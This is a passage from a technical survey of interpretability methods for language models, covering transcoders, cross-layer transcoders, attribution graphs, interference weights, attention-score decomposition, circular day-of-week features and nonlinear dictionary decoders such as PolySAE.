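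| Model (active features) | Interpretability: autoencoder / transcoder / skip | Loss increase: autoencoder / transcoder / skip |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (32) | 74.6% / 85.4% / 86.4% | 1.10% / 1.23% / 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M (64) | 71.8% / 83.7% / 86.9% | 0.79% / 1.46% / 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M (32) | 78.4% / – / 89.5% | 0.49% / – / 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (32) | 77.2% / – / 85.7% | 1.50% / – / 1.00% |
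| Gemma 2 2B (32) | 80.5% / – / 84.6% | 1.60% / – / 0.53% |

Skip transcoders scored better on both measures in every row. The ordinary transcoders were more interpretable than the autoencoders but less accurate, which conflicts with the accuracy results of Dunefsky and colleagues. The transcoder with 64 active features also did worse than the one with 32, even though it could use more features at once, so its training may have gone badly. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) likewise reports that ordinary transcoders are sometimes less accurate than autoencoders, and uses skip transcoders for that reason.

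The linear path adds connections between features. If the layer between features i and j has a skip transcoder, feature i also adds

z_i (w_j · W_skip d_i)

to feature j's pre-activation through that path, apart from normalisation. The factor in brackets is again a fixed number, so the path does not spoil the reading of connections from weights. But part of the MLP's work now passes through a matrix that has no features to interpret. Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of W_skip to future work. They expected skip transcoders to be better for finding circuits because of their smaller errors, but did not test this.

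### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since used transcoders for more than tracing circuits by hand. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) trained a skip transcoder on one layer of Pythia-160M and had a language model write an explanation of each feature. WeightLens, a tool reviewed in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), uses only the weights to infer what features mean. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) labels features by the texts that activate them and the tokens their decoder vectors promote, then often intervenes on the features to check the labels.

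*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to image models, tracing how they recognise icons for abstract concepts. In its circuits, features for concrete things such as fire and faces feed into the recognition of "angry", and interventions supported the role of these intermediate features. The transcoders keep 1,024 features active at a time, so a full list of contributions would be far longer than in the language-model examples.

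*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) applied transcoders to a version of Pythia-410M that predicts a cell's type from a list of its most active genes. For a cell from the lining of an artery, the circuit included contributions from three genes that biologists associate with such cells. However, the circuit was large, and many of its features responded to the wording of the prompt rather than genes. Only 7 of 20 randomly chosen features could be interpreted as responding to specific genes or gene families.

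The accuracy in this case was also poor. Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders raised the loss from 2.48 to 4.63, compared with 12.67 when the MLPs were removed, so the transcoders recovered about 79% of the loss reduction that the MLPs provide. But the rise of 2.15 means that the probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 8.6 on a geometric average, so even a circuit that describes the transcoders well may describe the original model badly.

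### The same output by another route

Errors of this kind can blur a distinction the original model makes. One of the nine features that Dunefsky and colleagues studied blind responds to "caught" as a participle. In the original model, its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00, so the feature distinguished the two uses much less clearly. A circuit built from those transcoders therefore can't fully explain how the original model separates them.

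A transcoder could also produce the right output in the wrong way, which measurements of accuracy would not reveal. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, constructs a case. The original network computes the absolute value of each coordinate of x, using two ReLU neurons per coordinate. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical copies of p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learned an extra feature of the form

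p · ReLU(λ p·x − c),

which recognises p and outputs p. The original network has nothing like it. Training favours this feature because it handles p with one active feature instead of three.

With λ = 1 and c = 2, for example, the feature's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, so the output is correct. But if the first coordinate rises from 1 to 1.1, the feature raises the first three coordinates of the output to 1.1, while the original network raises only the first. The virtual weights are misleading too. If an earlier feature writes only to coordinate 1 and a later feature reads only coordinate 2, the original network does not connect them, but both virtual weights on the route through the extra feature are 1.

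Olah points out that a transcoder has limited room to diverge in this way, because it has to match the model's output after every single MLP. He also tested a remedy, which adds the penalty

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

to the training loss. Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. On p, the original network's Jacobian is diagonal and the extra feature's is not, so the penalty discourages the feature. In the toy model it removed the feature almost completely. However, a transcoder can partly cheat by using features with steep slopes and very small activations. Olah also suspects that a perfect match would be undesirable in real models, where superposition adds many small slopes that no one needs to explain.

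*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in real models. Across 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, it finds many "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. In late layers, these features typically account for around half or more of all feature activations. On Gemma 3 4B, they also account for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. The remaining features match the MLP's Jacobian poorly, as we would expect if they reproduce its output through a different computation.

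They also tried using the neurons directly, keeping only the most active ones and correcting the result with a single trained linear map. This reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's next-token predictions closer to the original ones. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because they trained the linear map partly to preserve predictions, while transcoders normally learn only to reproduce the MLP's output. Still, it suggests that some of a transcoder's extra accuracy has little effect on the model's behavior.

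Neurons do worse than transcoder features on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and selected the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each one. In the text that activated each most, the transcoder feature responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. Neurons are also a poorer substitute in early layers, where few transcoder features resemble them. For late layers, where such features are common, the case for training a transcoder before tracing a circuit is now considerably weaker than it seemed in 2024.

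## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

The transcoders described so far each cover a single MLP, and circuits built from them become long when several layers repeat the same work. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an 18-layer Anthropic research model, which has to continue the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the circuit contains a path of length seven in which every feature represents Copenhagen and activates the next.

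The architecture may explain some of this repetition. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, so normalisation shrinks the effect of any contribution that stays the same size. Later layers therefore have to write the contribution again to preserve its effect.

### One encoder vector, many decoder vectors

A cross-layer transcoder lets a single feature do all this writing. Feature i at layer m reads the residual stream at that layer only:

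z_i = JumpReLU(w_i · x^m)

But it has a separate decoder vector d_i^ℓ for the MLP output of layer m and of each later layer ℓ. The estimated MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_i z_i d_i^ℓ,

where the sum runs over the features of all layers up to and including ℓ. In a model with ten layers, a feature at layer 3 has eight decoder vectors, all scaled by the same activation. A Copenhagen feature at layer 1 can thus supply the Copenhagen contributions of every later layer, and the chain of seven shrinks to features at layer 1. For a capital-city analogy of this kind, the average path from the prompt to the output had a length of 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

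The training loss adds up the squared reconstruction errors of all layers and the sparsity penalty

λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_i‖ z_i),

where ‖d_i‖ is the length of all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on the research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's production models. The largest had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% with 88 active features per token on the research model, and 21.7% with 235 on Haiku. The extra decoder vectors require a lot of compute, since each feature has on average about half as many as the model has layers. The group estimates that training 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, and 5 million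 for Gemma 2 9B about 3,844 hours. But cross-layer transcoders need fewer features for the same performance, so with equal training compute they did as well as per-layer transcoders or better.

### The local replacement model

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model that can run on its own. For the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text because they included only those the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement whose top prediction differs half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original. Its errors also accumulate because each layer receives the errors of earlier layers.

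A local replacement model removes the disagreement for any single prompt. To build it, one runs the original model on the prompt and records its MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation scales. One then replaces each MLP output y with the transcoder's estimate ŷ plus the error e = y − ŷ, a fixed vector for each layer and position, and holds the attention weights and normalisation scales at their recorded values. The local replacement model produces exactly the original's activations and output on this prompt, and its only nonlinearities are the features' activation functions.

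An attribution graph is a map of this local model. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t is

z_s w_st,

the source's activation times a weight that is fixed for the prompt. If both features are at the same position, and we leave out attention and normalisation, w_st is the virtual weight from the previous section with several decoder vectors instead of one:

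w_st = (Σ_ℓ d_s^ℓ) · w_t,

where the sum covers every layer from s's own up to the last one before t. Suppose s is at layer 3 and t at layer 6, and the decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5 have dot products of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 with w_t. The weight is then 0.6, and if s has activation 5, the edge is 3. Routes through attention heads add further terms, which depend on the recorded attention weights.

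The weights of a feature's incoming edges sum to its pre-activation, leaving biases aside. Error nodes contribute to this sum but have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to an error node ends there without an explanation.

### From 36 + 59 to 95

One published graph traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Features on the two numbers represent their last digits (6 and 9), their exact values, and their approximate sizes. These feed into features at the equals sign along three paths, one for the last digit of the sum and two for its size.

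On the last-digit path, a "lookup table" feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It excites a feature for sums that end in 5. Meanwhile, less precise lookup features lead to a feature for sums near 92. The last-digit and size features together activate a feature for sums that end in 95, and the model answers 95.

The lookup step is there because one layer of features can't detect a sum directly. Suppose a feature's pre-activation is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Then

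pre(1+4) + pre(2+3) = pre(1+3) + pre(2+4),

since both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to exceed its threshold on both terms on the left, so it would also exceed it on at least one term on the right, where the sum is 4 or 6. Features for particular pairs of digits avoid this, and a later layer can combine them.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their normal activations. Suppressing the features for the final 6 also suppressed the lookup feature and the two features for sums ending in 5 and 95, but left the feature for sums near 92 mostly intact. The model then output 98 with high confidence. Adding 9 + 9 for the last digit and keeping the tens digit would give 98, but the same rule would give 92 when the features for the final 9 are suppressed, and the model output 91.

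Addition is unusually easy to study because one can plot a feature's activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The researchers mislabelled some features when they looked only at ordinary texts. For example, they thought a lookup feature for 6 and 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5.

### Pruning, and the share of the errors

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge by its absolute value and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, its square contains the strengths of all two-step paths, its cube those of three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is therefore

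B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^(−1) − I.

Suppose an output token receives 0.6 of its input from feature 1 and 0.4 from feature 2, and feature 1 receives half of its input from feature 2. Feature 2's influence on the output is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The default settings keep the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 99.8% of the edges.

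The table shows the effect on one graph, for a prompt in which the model completes an invented acronym. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens, weighted by each node's influence. Pruned nodes count as errors.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

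The method ranks nodes without regard to sign, so strong suppression counts as much as strong excitation. Ding and colleagues build similar graphs for image models but follow only the positive edges, so their circuits omit suppression.

A second measure, the replacement score, is the share of the influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the unpruned graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders had a similar completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Their longer paths probably explain most of this difference. If every node gets 20% of its input from errors, 64% of the influence remains after two steps back towards the tokens, but only 41% after four.

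So even the better graph leaves 39% of the influence unexplained. Graphs for unusual prompts can be much worse. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request with scrambled spelling for password-stealing software, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not trace what led the model to refuse.

Reading a graph also takes much manual work. The features are often more specific than the explanation requires. For example, Haiku completed twelve prompts with the word "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. Researchers therefore group related features into "supernodes" by hand, which takes some judgment. A graph normally shows only active features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for well-known names suppress them. Explaining why the model invents an answer requires explaining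 why the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph does not show them.

### Interventions when a feature writes to several layers

The local replacement model matches the original on the unedited prompt by construction, so only interventions can show whether the two work in the same way. A cross-layer transcoder feature writes to several layers, so the edit formula for a single layer no longer suffices. Adding the feature's decoder vector at each layer as the model runs can count its effect twice. Suppose a feature contributes one unit to the MLP output of each of layers 2 and 3, and that in the original model the unit at layer 2 causes the one at layer 3. If we add a unit at layer 2, layer 3 already produces another, so adding one there as well gives two units at layer 3 instead of one.

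Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with "constrained patching". They choose a range of layers, change each recorded MLP output in that range by (c − z_i) d_i^ℓ, and hold the results fixed. Only the layers after the range respond to the edit, and the attention weights keep their original values throughout.

The group points out that this method confirms direct edges almost automatically, because a direct edge measures how much the source's decoder vectors add to the target's pre-activation, and the patch adds exactly those vectors. A better test is whether the target then affects later features and the output as the graph predicts. The case studies also used settings that favour visible effects. The group typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, and it often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changed the output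 too little.

More systematic tests gave mixed results. On 20 prompts, the group ablated every feature in the graph and measured the change in later features. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph, though some of this agreement probably comes from direct edges. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct the activations better, seemed slightly less faithful on this test.

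### Steps that a cross-layer feature can skip

Shorter paths are easier to read, but the model might follow a longer one. Suppose the layer 1 MLP detects Copenhagen and writes a unit vector p, and the layer 2 MLP reads p and writes a unit vector q for Denmark. Per-layer transcoders need two active features for this. A cross-layer transcoder can use one, which reads Copenhagen at layer 1 and has the decoder vectors p for layer 1 and q for layer 2. Both reconstructions are perfect, and the sparsity penalty favours the single feature. But if something erased p between the two layers, the original model would no longer write q, while the cross-layer feature still would, because it reads its input before the erasure.

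The Copenhagen example raises this problem. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to the original model if that model also works this way. They don't establish whether it does, and the per-layer graph isn't enough to tell, because per-layer transcoders can also reach the right output by a different route from the model's.

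Olah's reassurance about that danger is weaker for cross-layer transcoders. A per-layer transcoder has to reproduce each MLP's output from that MLP's own input, whereas a cross-layer transcoder can also use what it read several layers earlier. In the toy example, patching layer 1 alone would expose the shortcut, but patching both layers would not, because that sets both outputs directly. The two kinds of transcoder had broadly similar cosine similarities in the perturbation tests, so the skipped steps did not make the cross-layer version clearly worse on average.

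### Interference weights

An attribution graph describes only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to find circuits that hold in general by reading the virtual weights directly. Many of the largest virtual weights for a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to unrelated features. In a larger sample, a significant proportion of the positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

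These are interference weights, which come from the overlap between directions in superposition. They cause no problems in a graph for a single prompt, because an inactive source contributes zero however large its weight. Avoiding them was the main reason for studying attribution graphs, according to *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025).

One correction multiplies the virtual weight V_st by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

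V_st × E[z_s z_t] / E[z_t],

where E is the average over many tokens. If two features are never active together, the result is zero, even for a virtual weight of 2. If the virtual weight is 0.3 and the source has an average activation of 2 where the target is active, the result is 0.6 (assuming the target's activation is constant there). For the game feature, this ranking removed many of the unrelated connections.

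The correction can also promote connections with tiny virtual weights just because the two features often occur together. It handles suppression badly because if one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, and their connection gets a score of zero despite being important.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured interference more directly. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. They call a weight helpful if removing it raises the model's loss and harmful if removing it lowers the loss. The largest weight from the token "IN" directly to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so its effect is purely harmful. This weight doesn't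 involve a transcoder, so a badly trained dictionary can't have caused the interference.

They then ranked all the weights by their estimated effect on the output probabilities. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But keeping only 1%, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, damaged the model severely. In a random sample, nearly half the weights were helpful on average, so even without interference, tens of millions of weights would remain for a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a sparse description needs a different set of basic units, not just better filtering.

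### What fixed attention leaves out

Because the attention weights are held fixed, an attribution graph can show what information moved between positions, but not why the model moved it. For example, Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that token. For a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options, without showing why the model chose that option.

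Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by decomposing the attention scores, the numbers that softmax turns into attention weights. Apart from scaling, a head's score for attending from position q to position k is x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where W_QK is a fixed matrix. If we write both activation vectors as sums of decoder vectors, the score becomes

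Σ_i Σ_j z_i(q) z_j(k) (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j) + terms with b and e.

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at each position, and its last factor depends only on weights. With a linear decoder, the terms add up exactly to the score. The disadvantage is that there are many terms, since 100 active features at each position give 10,000 pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead looks for a few interpretable low-rank components.

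Understanding an edge also requires knowing which heads it passes through. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and connect only features in adjacent layers, so each edge passes through at most one head. This gives up an advantage of transcoders, because the connections through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

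In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle by matching the first name with the title before it. The researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where the relevant heads calculate their attention scores, and the model then predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensate when a few stop attending to "Sally".

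The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When Haiku is asked a question such as whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attend to "banana" if the stated colour fits, and others do if it doesn't. Haiku seems to check the colour this way rather than working out the banana's colour first and then comparing. Replacing "yellow" features with a "red" one in the inputs to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

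A decomposed score still does not fully explain attention, because softmax makes each attention weight depend on the scores of all positions. If a pair of features adds 2 to one position's score but every other score also rises by 2, the attention weights stay the same. Error terms also leave part of the computation unexplained. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the method showed that heads attend to the option marked by "correct answer" features, but error nodes hid much of how the model had identified that option as correct.

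### Open tools and a test on other models

Anthropic has released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for attribution graphs, written by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. It works with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. According to its PyPI page, users can also set features to chosen values to test a graph. Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

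Per-layer transcoders remain in use because they need less compute. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used them in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* to study how Qwen-3 models manage notes about a user, in tasks such as extracting a fact from a conversation and deciding whether to add, update, delete or keep a stored fact. For each task, the researchers collected the features that recurred across many graphs, ablated the top ten on new examples, and compared the effect with that of ablating random features from the same layers.

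In the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), the effects of the two ablations on the probability of the model's answer differed by 0.26 for the decision task but by less than 0.01 for extraction. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference for extraction was 0.70. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can make memory decisions before they can reliably extract the facts.

The result for extraction in the smallest model is also a reason to be cautious about fidelity figures. The replacement model had the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time, yet the features that recurred in its graphs had no detectable effect. The model may rely on many features that each have a small effect, or on attention, which the graphs hold fixed. At 8 billion parameters, ablating 100 features instead of ten raised the difference for extraction from 0.22 to 0.36, so a short list of top features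 can miss much of the computation.

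## What a sum of fixed directions misses, and nonlinear decoders

In the architectures described so far, each feature has one activation and a fixed decoder vector (or one per layer, in a cross-layer transcoder). This suits a concept that can be present to a greater or lesser degree, but it suits the day of the week less well, because the days form a cycle and no day is a larger amount of another. Part of the reconstruction error also seems to stay the same size as dictionaries grow. For these reasons, some researchers have proposed decoders whose output is not a weighted sum of fixed vectors.

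### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the decoder vectors of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity, then rebuilt activation vectors from one group of features at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, as did the months and the years of the 20th century, each from a different group of features. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

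Two coordinates can describe one two-dimensional feature or two separate features. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude, if roughly independent, are reducible. So is "breed of dog" if every breed has its own direction, because the breeds exclude each other. On a circle, knowing one of the coordinates cos θ and sin θ leaves at most two possible values for the other, however the axes are rotated. In their tests, the group for days of the week looked less reducible than typical groups.

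They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models did calendar arithmetic, such as adding a number of days to a day of the week. The results suggest that the models use the circles for these tasks.

Engels and colleagues note that the circles are still linear in one sense, since each lies in a flat plane. They contradict only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. The revised hypothesis is

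x = Σ_i V_i f_i,

where V_i is a fixed matrix with a few columns and f_i is a short list of numbers. For a circle, V_i has two columns and f_i is (cos θ, sin θ). A decoder of this form is linear too. Changing f_i to f_i′ changes x by V_i(f_i′ − f_i), whatever the other features are doing. So the circles count against studying decoder vectors one at a time, but they don't by themselves call for a nonlinear decoder.

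### Covering a curve with separate vectors

An ordinary autoencoder has no V_i, so it has to cover a circle with separate decoder vectors. Three vectors 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with at most two of them active. But a point midway between two of the vectors needs an activation of 1 on both, which adds 2λ to the L1 penalty, while a vector pointing straight at it would need a single activation of 1 and add only λ. Engels and colleagues therefore argue that the sparsity penalty leads the autoencoder to learn many vectors in the same plane.

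If the points are spread evenly around the circle and only one feature is active at a time, seven evenly spaced vectors leave about 6% of the squared length unexplained, and 14 leave about 2%. If there are only seven points, such as the days of the week, seven vectors leave nothing unexplained.

The reconstruction is then fine, but steering with one feature alone doesn't move the activation from one day to another. Suppose Monday's feature is active with value 1, and we add one unit of Tuesday's decoder vector. The two vectors are 51 degrees apart, so their sum points halfway between the days and is 1.8 times as long as either. To reach Tuesday, we also have to set Monday's feature to zero.

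Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest that this is one reason steering with single features is often ineffective. ("Manifold" here means a curve or curved surface along which a concept's values lie.) This is plausible, but there are competing explanations from the steering benchmarks, such as bad labels and features that detect a concept without promoting it.

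They distinguish three ways for an autoencoder to represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of features reproduces the whole manifold, and the group has no more features than the number of dimensions in the flat space around the manifold. In shattering, different features represent different parts of the manifold and are rarely active together. In dilution, which lies between the two, many overlapping features are active at each point, and no compact group accounts for the whole manifold.

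Bhalla and colleagues tested which of these happens in practice by training five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 to 256 active features per token. For each manifold, they added features one by one, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after they had added as many features as the manifold needs dimensions, which indicates dilution. On the manifold of calendar years, most autoencoders had some features for the last digit, active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

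Their standard for capturing a circle is slightly too strict. With nonnegative activations, two vectors can only produce points in the wedge between them, so a circle around the origin needs three. But one extra feature can't explain a plateau so far above the expected number.

The number of active features seems to matter. In artificial data made of known shapes such as circles, spheres and helices, about four active features captured the shapes best, and using more or fewer gave worse results. With too many, redundant features were active at every point.

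If a manifold is spread over many features, researchers have to find out which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do this by fitting the Ising model, which comes from physics, to the features' on-off patterns. The fitted model has a coupling for each pair of features. After accounting for all the other features, the coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A manifold then appears as a group of features with strong couplings, whether positive or negative.

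The couplings clearly separated the features of three known manifolds (colours, days and temperature), but the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors did not. This is a reason for caution about cosine similarity, which was originally used to find the circles, although the test covered only three features per manifold.

### Seven points or a ring?

All of this assumes that the curve between two days means something. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that assumption, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activation vectors for each day, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the layer 2 activation vector along it at constant speed. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The later layers were also least sensitive to small changes near the seven days. Earlier work had found that such stable regions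 are typical of naturally occurring activation vectors.

When they moved along the curve at layer 28, close to the output, the changes were smoother. Bhalla and colleagues had also reported smooth changes in token probabilities when steering from one day to the next. But smoothness is weak evidence for a continuous concept, because the probabilities vary continuously with the activation vector and will pass through intermediate values even if nothing meaningful lies between the two days.

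The space between Monday and Tuesday could most obviously represent Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found that later times shift a day's representation towards the next day. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this, but the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

The model represents the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. When the model had to complete "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving along the circle had almost no effect on the predicted hour. Moving in the direction that separates late from early times, which lies outside the plane, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

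Sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps either. Changing the balance between the two days mainly moved the activation vector along the line from the centre to a day. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, the days formed seven clusters with little between them.

The term z_i d_i exactly describes a line from the centre to a day, with z_i setting the distance along it. A dictionary with one feature per day may therefore fit the model better for weekdays than a two-dimensional feature. It still leaves out the order of the days, which one can recover only by comparing decoder vectors. These tests covered only the days of the week, and concepts such as colour or temperature may well be continuous.

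### The error that larger dictionaries leave

A second kind of evidence comes from the reconstruction error e. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split it into two parts using public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted the matrix T that best predicts e from x on 150,000 activation vectors, and checked the prediction on 97,000 others. This gives

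e = Tx + (e − Tx).

The linear error is Tx, and the nonlinear error is the remainder. (The prediction also includes a constant, omitted here.)

The linear prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error e. It explained less when the dictionary was larger or more features were active. The squared size of the error, ‖e‖², was easier to predict, and in most layers a linear function of x explained 70% to 95% of its variance. Larger and smaller autoencoders had high error on mostly the same tokens.

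In middle layers of the two Gemma models, with the number of active features fixed, larger dictionaries reduced the total error, almost entirely by reducing its linear part. The nonlinear part stayed at a roughly constant share of the variance in x, though in other layers it shrank somewhat. The reduction in the linear part makes sense if that part consists largely of features the autoencoder has not yet learned, because a missing feature contributes z_i d_i to e, and a linear map can often estimate z_i from x.

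To test whether the two parts differ, Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each. They started from an autoencoder with about 16,000 features for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the parts are about equally large. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable.

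The nonlinear part of the error also affects the model's loss. Replacing x with its reconstruction raises the loss, and adding back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error undid the rise roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Nonlinear error doesn't prove that the model represents anything nonlinearly, because the encoder can also cause it. For example, when the simple ReLU encoder uses the three vectors 120 degrees apart as its encoder vectors, it reconstructs d_1 and d_2 with zero error. Any linear map that predicts these errors also predicts zero error for d_1 + d_2. But for that input the encoder returns half the correct activations, so the actual error is half of d_1 + d_2, even though the representation is linear.

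Engels and colleagues checked this possibility by replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, which searches for a better code for each x. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, while the nonlinear part hardly changed. The encoder therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause, although the search still used the dictionary learned with that encoder.

Covering curves with too few vectors doesn't explain a constant error very well either. Doubling the number of vectors on a circle cuts the error to about a quarter, so this error should shrink as dictionaries grow, unless the new features go elsewhere. It is still unclear what the nonlinear part contains. Some of it comes from earlier activations, since the features of the preceding attention, MLP and residual-stream activations each predicted between 4% and 14% of it.

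### PolySAE

If the missing part comes from features that combine in a nonlinear way, the natural remedy is to let the decoder multiply them. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, keep the usual encoder and use the decoder

x̂ = b + Σ_i z_i a_i + λ_2 Σ_ij z_i z_j B_ij + λ_3 Σ_ijk z_i z_j z_k Γ_ijk.

Here a_i is an ordinary decoder vector, B_ij is a fixed vector for a pair of features, and Γ_ijk is a fixed vector for a triple. The scalars λ_2 and λ_3 are also learned. If both are zero, the decoder reduces to the linear one.

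With 16,384 features and 768 dimensions, as in their autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, a separate vector for every ordered pair would take about 206 billion numbers. PolySAE therefore builds the products from a small number of weighted sums of the activations, typically around 64:

s_r = Σ_i u_ir z_i.

The pair term is then λ_2 Σ_r s_r² c_r, where each c_r is a fixed vector. Multiplying out the squares gives B_ij = Σ_r u_ir u_jr c_r, so the vectors for all pairs lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions. For GPT-2 Small, the extra terms add about 3% to the number of parameters, which is far too little for the decoder to act as a lookup table.

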